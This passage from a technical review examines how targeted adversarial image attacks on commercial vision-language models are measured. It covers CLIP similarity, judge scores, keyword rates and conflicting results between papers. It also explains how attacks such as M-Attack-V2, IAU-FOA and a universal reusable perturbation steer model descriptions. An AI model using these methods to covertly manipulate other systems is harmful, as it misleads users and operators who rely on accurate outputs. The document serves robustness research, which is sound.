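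Mistretta and colleagues observed something similar when they adjusted text rather than an image. They changed four artificial words until CLIP's text embedding of them approached the embedding of a photograph, then used the result to search for similar photographs. The search worked best after 17 steps, when the similarities were like those between ordinary texts and images. By step 1,000, the artificial text was closer to the photograph, but the search results were worse. Its embedding had drifted out of the region where text embeddings lie, so the search no longer benefited from CLIP's training in comparing texts with images.

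Similarity can also mislead when an attack matches images with images. In the tests of M-Attack by Li and colleagues, the scheme without cropping had the highest similarity on the surrogate models but the lowest success rate on the victim models. An attack counted as a success if a language model judge gave the two descriptions a score above 0.3.

The high similarity is expected, because this scheme was the only one that maximised exactly that quantity. Similarity could still be useful within a single scheme. For M-Attack, 200 extra optimisation steps improved the results on Gemini and Claude by about 10%. But a higher surrogate similarity is not a good reason to prefer one attack method to another.

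### When the attack maximises its own score

A strong defence of target similarity is that it is computed from the victim's output, whereas surrogate similarity is computed from the image before any victim has processed it. With ViT-B/32, an attacker can adjust more than 150,000 pixel values to reach a surrogate similarity of 0.570. The attacker cannot optimise the output's text embedding directly in this way, and can change it only by making the victim produce different words. If the output still describes an armchair, the perturbation has raised target similarity very little.

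The defence is weaker for the query-based attack, which maximises target similarity itself. At each step, the attacker moves the image towards the noisy versions whose responses score higher. Suppose one version makes the victim write "a chair with curves like a car" and another "a hand drawn sketch of a chair". The first mentions a car, but CLIP might score the second higher because it shares more words with the target, "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". The attack would then move towards sketches of chairs, which would raise the final score.

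A simple model shows how much such errors could matter. Write the score of a response as S = M + E, where M depends on how well its meaning matches the target and E is the encoder's error. Suppose that M and E are independent and normally distributed across the possible responses, with variances m² and e². If the search raises the average score by G simply by selecting responses with high scores, then

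average rise in M = G × m² / (m² + e²)

and the rest of G is error. If errors make up 40% of the variance and the score rises by 0.20, only 0.12 of the rise reflects a better match in meaning.

### Encoders that the attack did not use

The natural check is to score the responses with another encoder. The query-based attack uses a single text encoder, and Zhao and colleagues report scores from five, so at least four of them had no part in the queries. This table, calculated from their results, shows how much the query stage added to the score from image matching:

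| Victim | RN50 | RN101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.107 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.299 | 0.367 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| LLaVA | 0.152 | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.108 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.098 |

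The gains are unlikely to be an artefact of a single encoder. If the search had mainly exploited one encoder's quirks, that encoder should show a much larger gain than the others, and none does. ViT-L/14 has the largest gain for five of the six victims, but its scores also start lower, which leaves more room for improvement.

They could still come from errors that all five encoders share. In the simple model, suppose a second encoder's errors have the same variance as the first's and a correlation r with them. Its average rise is then

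G × (m² + r e²) / (m² + e²)

With the same numbers as before, an encoder with unrelated errors (r = 0) would show only the true improvement of 0.12. An encoder with r = 0.9 would show a rise of 0.192, almost the full 0.20. So similar gains on every encoder can mean either that the improvement is real or that the encoders share the same errors.

OpenAI trained all five encoders on the same data with the same objective. Dumpala and colleagues tested three models from this family, with between 151 million and 623 million parameters, and found pass rates for swapped objects of 19.7%, 21.5% and 16.7%. These averages show that the models have a weakness of the same kind and similar size, though they may not fail on the same sentences.

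An encoder from another developer is a better check, but it isn't fully independent either. When Mistretta and colleagues replaced a caption's text embedding with an image-like one, caption search improved for OpenAI's CLIP and for other models. The average score rose from 42.8 to 45.3 and from 45.1 to 47.0 for two models trained on the DataComp data set, and from 40.8 to 44.4 for SigLIP, which uses a different training objective. So CLIP's difficulty in comparing texts with texts isn't specific to OpenAI's data or to one training objective.

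How much the CLIP encoders' shared errors matter depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to replace an armchair with a sports car, shared errors are unlikely to account for a large gain, because CLIP's text encoders are fairly good at distinguishing objects. BLIP-2's response about a pencil drawing of a sports car shows that the query-based attack can actually change the subject of a response. If success depends on a number, a negation or who did what to whom, agreement among CLIP encoders is weak evidence. A sentence encoder trained without images would make some different errors, but All-MiniLM does no better than CLIP on swapped objects, so its agreement wouldn't establish that the response has the roles right. Asking the victim model directly about the relevant detail would be a better test.

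## What do language-model judges and keyword counts show instead?

An average similarity may not show how many responses describe the target, so many papers also report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses that pass a success test. In some papers, a language model compares each response with the target, and in others the test counts keywords. A success rate is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity, but it depends heavily on the test's wording and pass mark.

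### Do the two measures agree?

Three papers report target similarity and a judge's verdicts for the same attacks. *InstructTA* introduced an attack in which GPT-4 guesses the user's question from the target text. To measure success, the paper asked GPT-4 whether each response and its target "describe the same objects or things" and counted the yes answers in 1,000 attempts. *Chain of Attack* also gave GPT-4 a description of the original image so that GPT-4 could distinguish responses that matched the target from those that were merely wrong. Cao and colleagues used the same test for their attack, IPGA, which uses a VLM's connector as well as its vision encoder.

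One advantage of a judge is that its baseline is close to zero. For unaltered images, GPT-4 accepted between 0 and 4 responses per 1,000 in *InstructTA*, depending on the victim model, and none in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Target similarity for unaltered images was between 0.30 and 0.49 in the same two papers.

Target similarity and the GPT-4 judge usually rank attacks on the same victim in the same order. The three papers' main results contain 185 pairs of attacks on the same victim. The two measures agree on which attack is stronger in 164 of these pairs and disagree in 19, and the other two are ties. In all 19 disagreements, the similarities differ by 0.016 or less. On the captioner ViECap, for example, matching the image to the target text gave a higher similarity than matching it to a target image (0.770 against 0.754) but a lower success rate (69.3% against 76.6%).

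The sizes of the gaps are another matter. Each pair of rows in this table has nearly the same gain in similarity, or at least a similar one, but very different gains in success:

| Paper | Victim | Attacks compared | Gain in similarity | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructTA* | BLIP-2 | Image matching, InstructTA | 0.028 | 10.5 points |
| *InstructTA* | MiniGPT-4 | Image matching, InstructTA | 0.028 | 3.6 points |
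| *Chain of Attack* | ViECap | Text matching, Chain of Attack | 0.053 | 29.1 points |
| *Chain of Attack* | UniDiffuser | Image matching, Chain of Attack | 0.052 | 4.2 points |
| Cao and colleagues | BLIP-2 | Chain of Attack, IPGA | 0.042 | 12.9 points |
| Cao and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Chain of Attack, IPGA | 0.057 | 6.4 points |

One reason is that a success rate changes only when responses cross the pass mark. On UniDiffuser, image matching already had a success rate of 90.0%, so a better attack had little room to improve it. The success rate can also rise when similarity barely changes. When *InstructTA* doubled its perturbation budget on BLIP-2 from 8 to 16, similarity rose only from 0.588 to 0.595, but the success rate rose from 51.9% to 60.5%.

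Comparisons between victim models are less reliable, as MiniGPT-4's results have already shown. The InstructTA attack had a higher similarity on InstructBLIP (0.697) than on BLIP-2 (0.588), yet GPT-4 accepted only 300 responses from InstructBLIP and 519 from BLIP-2. The clean baselines, 0.349 and 0.303, are too close to explain the reversal. GPT-4 may have accepted more of BLIP-2's responses because they are short, such as "a table full of donuts and other pastries", and contain little that could contradict the target.

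### Partial credit

*Chain of Attack* calculates its attack success rate (ASR) by averaging scores from GPT-4, which gives a response 1 if it matches the target, 0.5 if it is unrelated to both the target and the original description, and 0 if it still resembles the original. An attack that always produced unrelated descriptions would therefore have a success rate of 50% without ever matching the target.

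The paper also reports how often the model was fooled, meaning that the response got either 0.5 or 1. If the published ASR follows the formula, then

share of complete successes = 2 × ASR − share fooled

For the paper's own attack on ViECap, this gives 2 × 98.4 − 99.5 = 97.3%, so partial credit adds little to the ASR. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, it gives 2 × 14.5 − 28.4 = 0.6%, and for the 13-billion-parameter version, 2 × 12.3 − 24.3 = 0.3%. The paper does not explicitly say that its table uses the formula, but the numbers are consistent with it. In all ten results for LLaVA, the ASR is slightly more than half the share fooled, as it would be if nearly all the responses counted as fooled were irrelevant.

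Complete successes could then account for at most 0.006 of the smaller LLaVA's 0.041 rise in target similarity. Most of the rise would have come from responses that did not describe the target.

Cao and colleagues kept the three marks but counted only complete successes, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those in the paper that introduced the test.

### Counting keywords

Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate (KMR) alongside their attack, M-Attack. Earlier papers had looked for words naming an image's main object, but had no clear rule for choosing that object or deciding which words matched it. Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then searched the attacked model's response for each keyword or a phrase with a similar meaning, so "chew" could match "bite".

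If a target has k keywords and the response matches m of them, the response passes at threshold θ when

m / k ≥ θ

The paper uses thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which it describes as roughly one match, half the keywords and all of them. With three keywords, one match scores 0.33 and passes only the 0.25 threshold, while two matches score 0.67 and also pass the 0.5 threshold. With five keywords, one match scores 0.2 and passes none, so the result depends partly on the number of keywords.

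*InstructTA* describes a failure in which the target text had two giraffes, a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man. The attacked LLaVA-1.5 mentioned giraffes but didn't describe the full scene. If the keywords were "giraffe", "man" and "woman" and the response named only giraffes, it would pass at a threshold of 0.25 and fail at 0.5.

These are Li and colleagues' results for M-Attack on 100 images, with ε = 16. The last column uses a language-model judge, which rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1.

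| Victim | KMR, threshold 0.25 | KMR, threshold 0.5 | KMR, all keywords | Judge score above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |

The attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 95% or 13% of cases, depending on the test. The judge passed 95 responses but only 82 passed the loosest keyword test, so at least 13 passed the judge with fewer than a quarter of the keywords. Either the judge was lenient about those responses, or the keywords described details that mattered little to the overall description.

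The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o mentions every keyword when it describes the real target images. The person labelling an image may list things that GPT-4o would leave out. If GPT-4o mentioned every keyword for only 40 of the 100 target images, an attack that made it do so in 13 cases would be about a third as good as showing it the real images.

Responses can also pass the loosest keyword test, KMR at 0.25, when an attack fails. The image-matching attack from 2023 had judged success rates of only 0% to 2% on these three models, but 4% to 9% of its responses passed this test. Unrelated pictures can share a keyword by chance, so this version of KMR needs a clean baseline, as target similarity does.

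KMR shares a weakness that researchers found in CLIP, because it checks whether a response mentions the keywords but ignores how the words fit together. For the keywords "woman", "pushing" and "man", the responses "a woman pushing a man" and "a man pushing a woman" would both pass even the strictest test. A response about a kitchen "with no toaster" could match the keyword "toaster".

### How the judge score works

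Li and colleagues compute the judge score, which many attack papers call GPTScore, by having the victim model describe both the altered image and the real target image. A language model then compares the two descriptions. Wang and colleagues use the same procedure to evaluate PRAF-Attack.

The victim's own description of the target image has therefore replaced the target text. This removes much of the problem with style, because the same model writes both descriptions. A wordy victim no longer lowers the score, and a perfect attack should usually score close to 1.

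But the attacker no longer chooses the reference text, which depends on the victim model, the prompt and perhaps random sampling. If the victim mistakes a Porsche for another make in the real drawing, a successful attack has to reproduce that mistake. A high score therefore shows that the victim describes two images alike, which is weaker evidence of control than getting it to produce a particular sentence. KMR doesn't have this problem, since its keywords are the same for every victim.

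Both papers print the same instructions for the judge. The main question is whether the two texts have the same subject. The instructions tell the judge not to penalise differences in phrasing or minor details, and to give a high score when one text adds information without contradicting the other. The scale, in paraphrase, is:

| Judge score | Relation between the descriptions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Almost the same meaning |
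| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, though some details differ |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but from another perspective or with details missing |
| 0.3–0.5 | Related, but not highly similar |
| 0.0–0.2 | Unrelated, or about entirely different subjects |

Li and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success, so their 95% can include responses rated on their scale as related but not highly similar. If GPT-4o described the sketch of a Porsche as a sketch, and the altered image as a photograph of old cars at a rally, the two descriptions might score in that range. Wang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, where the scale begins to require the same subject.

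The scale leaves some choices to the judge, because its bands overlap at 0.5 and omit 0.25. The instructions also don't specify whether reversed roles or a wrong number count as minor details or contradictions, although CLIP similarity tends to miss both kinds of error. A language model could detect them, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to check for them.

### What the threshold does to the result

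Wang and colleagues report success rates for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. These are their results for PRAF-Attack on 1,000 image pairs, with two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% |

Every row uses the same responses with a different threshold. The attack succeeds on GPT-4o nine times in ten if a response only has to be about the same subject, but one time in five if the meaning has to be almost identical. The threshold also affects how much more robust the newer model, GPT-5.4, seems. The success rate on GPT-4o is about 1.5 times that on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5, and about seven times at 0.9.

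The threshold can change which attack looks best. With GPT-4o as the victim, Wang and colleagues found that MPCAttack, which combines several types of surrogate encoder, beat M-Attack-V2 at a threshold of 0.5, with 87.9% against 83.9%. At 0.8, M-Attack-V2 was ahead, with 39.5% against 38.3%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but MPCAttack had clearly lost the four-point lead it held at 0.5.

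Li and colleagues saw a similar change on Claude 3.5 when they repeated their comparison with 1,000 images. At a threshold of 0.3, AnyAttack, which uses a trained network to generate perturbations, scored 21.1% and M-Attack scored 19.4%. At 0.5, M-Attack scored higher, with 5.5% compared with 4.6% for AnyAttack. AnyAttack therefore produced slightly more responses on the right theme, while M-Attack produced slightly more about the right subject.

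M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o, at the same threshold of 0.3, fell from 95% with 100 images to 86.8% with 1,000. With 100 images, a rate near 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so chance alone would not usually produce an eight-point difference. The smaller set may have been somewhat easier.

Changing the threshold doesn't always change the success rate. In Li and colleagues' test with 1,000 images, the success rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for both attacks on all three victims, and so are the rates at 0.6 and 0.7. Apparently none of the 6,000 scores fell between those thresholds. The judge scored on a scale from 0 to 1 but used only a few values, so raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by 25 percentage points, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 didn't change the rate.

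### Why do papers disagree about the same attack?

Reported success rates for two attacks on GPT-4o differ widely between papers. Li and colleagues report 42% for AnyAttack and 2% for AdvDiffVLM, which uses a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues report 0.9% for AnyAttack and 29.1% for AdvDiffVLM, so the ranking is also reversed.

The threshold explains part of the gap for AnyAttack. Li and colleagues' 42% uses a threshold of 0.3 and Wang and colleagues' 0.9% uses 0.5. The table compares the two papers at the same thresholds, with 1,000 images in each:

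| Threshold | M-Attack, Li and colleagues | M-Attack, Wang and colleagues | AnyAttack, Li and colleagues | AnyAttack, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 38.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 22.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces Li and colleagues' figure for AnyAttack from 41.9% to 8.2%, which is still nine times the other paper's figure. The two papers' results for M-Attack agree fairly well, so their judges, prompts and versions of GPT-4o can't have differed drastically in strictness. The remaining gap probably comes from how each team ran AnyAttack, or from target images that suited AnyAttack's trained network in one paper but not in the other.

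The difference in thresholds makes the two papers' results for AdvDiffVLM harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues report a 4.1% success rate at the stricter threshold of 0.8, twice Li and colleagues' figure at 0.3. The keyword counts confirm that the attack had almost no effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. Only 2% of GPT-4o's responses to AdvDiffVLM's images passed the loosest keyword test, fewer than for the ineffective attack from 2023.

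The known differences in set-up don't settle the matter. Both teams took their clean images from the same 2017 competition data set. Wang and colleagues took their target images from MS-COCO and prompted the victim models for a single sentence of at most 20 words. A different prompt could change what a description leaves out, but it would affect M-Attack too. Both teams ran AnyAttack and M-Attack with a perturbation limit of ε = 16, while AdvDiffVLM has no such limit.

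The strength of the perturbations doesn't explain the conflict either. Li and colleagues report the root-mean-square change, a kind of average over all pixel values. On the 0–255 scale, it was about 9 for M-Attack, 13 for AnyAttack and 24 for AdvDiffVLM. Wang and colleagues report a measure of image quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which one can convert approximately:

root-mean-square change ≈ 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20)

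This gives about 9, 14 and 21, so AdvDiffVLM altered the images slightly more in the paper where it failed. Differences in the code, the settings or the direction of the changes could still explain the failure, but the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

Results for M-Attack also conflict. With ε = 8, *InstructTA* found 17 successes in 1,000 on BLIP-2 and 10 on LLaVA-1.5, while Li and colleagues report 82% on GPT-4o with the same budget. The two papers use different tests and victims, but a strict judge can't be the main explanation for the gap, because target similarity was also low in *InstructTA*. On BLIP-2, M-Attack raised it only from 0.303 to 0.346, while ordinary image matching reached 0.560. M-Attack evidently had little effect on the responses in that experiment. Image matching also had an advantage there, because its surrogate was the same type of vision encoder as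 the victim's.

Conflicting results for the Chain of Attack method are easier to explain. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, its success rate is 12.3% in its own paper and 49.5% in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report 0.3% on a newer LLaVA of the same size. Most of the 12.3% comes from partial credit, and the rate of complete success was probably only about 0.3%. Cao and colleagues also used a surrogate encoder of the same type as the victim's and ran the attack for 200 steps instead of 100. Their higher target similarity, 0.691 compared with 0.458 in the original paper, is consistent with this explanation.

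In all these cases, a team ran other people's attacks as baselines for its own. A baseline may therefore score low because of an unsuitable surrogate or poor settings, so a single paper is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

### How good are the judges?

These papers contain little direct evidence that the judges agree with people. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of GPT-4o's keyword matches by hand to check their consistency, but did not publish an agreement rate. *Chain of Attack* uses GPT-4 in the role of a human judge and prints its reasoning for several cases, which lets readers check those cases but not the overall error rate. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human raters and don't name the judge model.

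The clean images provide only a limited check. The near-zero success rates GPT-4 assigns to them show that it seldom mistakes an unrelated description for a match, but unrelated descriptions, such as those of a bird and a tennis lesson, are easy to tell apart. Responses that have something in common with the target are harder to judge, and a strong attack produces many of them.

In one example from *Chain of Attack*, the target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the victim model described "a small bus traveling down a street". GPT-4 noted that both texts involve transport but that the scenes differ in their main details, and gave the response 0.5. Under the instructions, 0.5 means that the response is unrelated to the target, so none of the three options fits a partial match. The response counts as half a success in that paper and as a failure under Cao and colleagues' rule. On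 the scale from 0 to 1, a judge could reasonably call it related but not highly similar, which would make it a full success at a threshold of 0.3.

The same prompt also seems to contain a mistake. It reserves the top mark for a generated text that is similar to "the actual generated text", which presumably should say "the target text". GPT-4 applied the intended meaning in the printed examples, but the prompt relies on it doing so every time.

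Using related models in several roles also risks bias. In *InstructTA*, a version of GPT-4 wrote the target texts and GPT-4 judged the responses. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o both as a victim model and to match keywords in the victims' descriptions. A model may rate wording like its own more highly, although these experiments don't test for this.

A sample of human ratings would make it possible to correct for a judge's errors. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the responses that people consider successful and a share b of those they consider failures. If p is the true success rate, then

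reported rate = a × p + b × (1 − p), so p = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

If human raters found that the judge accepts 95% of true successes (a = 0.95) and 15% of failures (b = 0.15), the 60.8% for PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 would correspond to a true success rate of (0.608 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or about 57%. If b were 0.40 because the judge accepted many near misses, the true rate would be about 38%. The raters would have to look at responses from the same attack and victim, since b depends on how many of the failures are near misses.

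Human ratings would also help with repeatability. CLIP's weights don't change, but a company can change or withdraw a commercial judge, and the same responses might then get different scores. Publishing the responses, with human ratings for some of them, would let other researchers check a new judge against the old results.

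## How well can current models be steered to a chosen description?

In October, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published tests of M-Attack-V2 on six commercial models. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its standard form uses only CLIP encoders as surrogates.

The main test used 100 pairs of clean and target images with ε = 16. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the victims, judged how similar the descriptions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. It also checked the responses for hand-labelled keywords. The paper doesn't state the prompt that the victims received. All columns except the fifth give judged success rates:

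| Victim | Image matching (2023) | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords | M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0–2% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1–3% | 40% | 61% | 16% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2–4% | 24% | 76% | 18% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1–2% | 85% | 97% | 48% | 99% | not tested |
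| Grok 4.7 | 1–5% | 95% | 98% | 47% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1–2% | 88% | 95% | 35% | 99% | 88% |

The image-matching attack from 2023 almost never works on these models. The paper compares only transfer attacks, so it leaves out the query-based version, which did better in 2023.

Far fewer of M-Attack-V2's responses contain every keyword than pass the judge, so most of its successes get the general subject right but miss something that a person labelled in the target image. The 2023 attack matched every keyword in at most 1% of cases, so chance can't explain M-Attack-V2's full matches. But 11% to 18% of the 2023 attack's responses contained at least a quarter of the keywords, so chance can explain some of the partial matches.

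### How stable are the percentages?

M-Attack-V2's success rates were 1 to 15 percentage points lower with 1,000 pairs than with 100. People had chosen keywords for only the original 100 target images, so GPT-6 Astra labelled the other 900. On the original 100, its keywords gave the same pass-or-fail result as the human ones in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on the threshold.

The results also vary between runs with the same stated settings. The paper reports 58%, 72% and 76% for GPT-6 Luna, and 60%, 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra. The victim models sampled their answers at random, which may account for part of the spread. With this much variation and only 100 test pairs, a gap of a few points between two attacks on the GPT-6 models is weak evidence that one is better.

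Smaller budgets reduce success much more on some models than on others. These results for M-Attack-V2 come from one of the other runs, so the last column differs from the first table:

| Victim | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

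The budget matters because a person may notice larger changes. In a separate study, participants labelled each of 50 images, half of them altered, as clean or perturbed. They caught 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. They were looking for perturbations, so an ordinary user would probably catch fewer.

### Surrogates beyond CLIP

The two extra surrogates in the first table are DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. Adding them raised M-Attack-V2's success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, so some of these models' apparent resistance came from the choice of surrogates.

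The idea of combining these kinds of encoder comes from MPCAttack, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. MPCAttack joins the features from CLIP, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 into one long embedding. It then moves the altered image's embedding towards the target's and away from the original photograph's. InternVL3-1B also generates a description of the target image, and CLIP's encoding of that description forms part of the target embedding.

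In a test on 1,000 images with ε = 16 and a success threshold of 0.5, MPCAttack succeeded in 78.4% of cases on GPT-4o, 88.0% on GPT-5 and 78.9% on Gemini 2.0, but only 8.2% on Claude 3.5. The models were prompted for one concise sentence of at most 20 words.

The paper also used Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. In this test, the judge compared responses with the human captions instead of the victim's description of the target image. Success fell to 24.8% on GPT-5 and 23.2% on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that each caption describes the picture from a different angle, so a model's description may not cover what a particular caption mentions. If so, even a perfect attack would fail to match some captions. The test also used different photographs, which may be why success on Claude 3.5 rose to 15.5%.

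### Making the perturbation survive changes in brightness and colour

The highest published results on several other recent models come from IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack. It appears in Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. At each step, the attack makes five copies of the altered image, from a quarter to four times the original brightness, and gives each a random tint. A pixel value v in colour channel c becomes

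v′ = β_c × s × v

where s is the brightness factor and β_c, between 0.5 and 1.5, is a random factor for that channel. With s = 0.5 and a red factor of 1.2, for example, a red value of 100 becomes 60. The attack averages the gradients from all five copies, so a perturbation that works only at one brightness gains little.

IAU-FOA also relaxes the way FOA-Attack matches parts of images. FOA-Attack has to pair every cluster of patches in the altered image with something in the target, even if nothing there resembles it. In the avocado armchair example, the plain background might have no counterpart in the drawing of the Porsche. IAU-FOA gives such clusters less weight. In an ablation with 100 pairs on six commercial models, the full method had an average success rate of 85.5%. The rate fell to 81.2% with FOA-Attack's matching and to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour.

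The main tests used 1,000 pairs, ε = 16 and the prompt "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". GPT-4o was the judge, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026, the team tested five recent models:

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
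| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's 66.7% is not directly comparable with M-Attack-V2's results on GPT-6, because the victims, judge and threshold all differ.

The two teams also disagree about the older attacks. In the M-Attack-V2 paper, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models when both used the same surrogates. Jia and colleagues found the two attacks within one point of each other on the GPT-5.6 models. The disagreement could come from the different victim models or thresholds, or from how each team ran the other attacks, as in earlier disagreements between papers.

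Small test sets again gave higher figures. On the same six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. The images in the smaller set were probably just easier, since M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about 10 points higher on it, though some of IAU-FOA's settings were chosen using 100-pair tests, which could have inflated its 85.5%.

### One perturbation for many images

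These attacks compute a new perturbation for every photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, instead look for a single pattern δ that makes any photograph pass for a given target. In simplified form, their attack, TarVRoM-Attack, solves

maximise the average over i of cos(f(xᵢ + δ), f(x_tgt)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

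where x₁, x₂ and so on are the photographs available for the optimisation. The pattern can't depend on a shadow or outline in one of them, because it has to work on the others too.

For each of 100 target images, the team computed a pattern from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 new ones. The success threshold was 0.3. The table compares TarVRoM-Attack with FOA-Attack, whose perturbations the team reused on photographs for which it had not computed them:

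| Victim | FOA-Attack, new photographs | TarVRoM-Attack, original 20 | TarVRoM-Attack, new photographs | TarVRoM-Attack, new photographs, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 85.5% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 3.1% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

An ordinary perturbation loses almost all its effect on a different photograph, while a shared one keeps most of its effect on GPT-4o and Gemini. How well a shared perturbation transfers depends heavily on the number of photographs used in the optimisation. With only two, it worked on GPT-4o for 95% of the original photographs but 9% of new ones.

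TarVRoM-Attack also gives more weight to the parts of a photograph that resemble the target, and it starts from a pattern trained on many targets. Starting from that pattern raised the success rate on new photographs with GPT-4o from 52.0% to 61.7%. An attacker could compute such a pattern once and add it to any number of images with almost no further computation.

### Differences between model families

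OpenAI's newer models are harder to steer than its older ones, while Anthropic's are easier. M-Attack-V2, with the same CLIP surrogates and threshold, gave these results:

| Provider | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 100% | GPT-6 Astra: 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7: 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95% |

The judge also changed, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. A stricter judge could explain part of OpenAI's drop, but not Anthropic's rise. The judge alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because MPCAttack's results show the same pattern with GPT-4o or its smaller version as the judge and a threshold of 0.5. MPCAttack's success rate was 88.0% on GPT-5 in its own paper and 39.0% on GPT-5.4 in tests by Jia and colleagues. On Claude, it rose from 8.2% for Claude 3.5 to 68.3% for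 Claude Opus 5.

The reasons are unknown, because the providers don't disclose their vision encoders or how they process images. Zhao and colleagues' tests with only two surrogates at a time offer a clue. On Claude 3.7, attacks made with a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded in 70% of cases, while those made with three pairs with smaller patches succeeded in 5% to 16%. On GPT-4o, the smaller patches did better, at 91% to 96% against 79%. Claude 3.7's encoder may have resembled the first pair, or Anthropic may have resized images in a way that favoured coarse patterns.

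A low success rate can also be due more to the attack than to the model. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 38.3% of cases and IAU-FOA in 67.2%, with the same surrogates, budget and judge. The first figure alone would have made GPT-5.4 look far more robust than it was. The remaining differences between model families could come from the encoders, image processing or deliberate hardening, and we can't tell which from success rates alone.

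The initial similarity between the clean and target images explains very little about whether an attack succeeds. In IAU-FOA's attacks on six commercial models, the two images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 when the attack succeeded and 0.466 when it failed.

### Does reasoning help?

M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 98% of cases against the reasoning model o3. The model sometimes detected odd visual artefacts but still gave a description close to the target. All the keywords appeared in 23% of its responses, so the details were often incomplete.

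Zooming in may not help much because M-Attack-V2 optimises crops of the image, so an enlarged region can also contain features of the target. To resist the attack, the model would have to treat the artefacts as a reason to doubt what the rest of the image seems to show.

More reasoning didn't clearly protect GPT-5 either. The success rate was 100% at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high, and differences this small could be chance. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would protect those models.

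### Filtering the image

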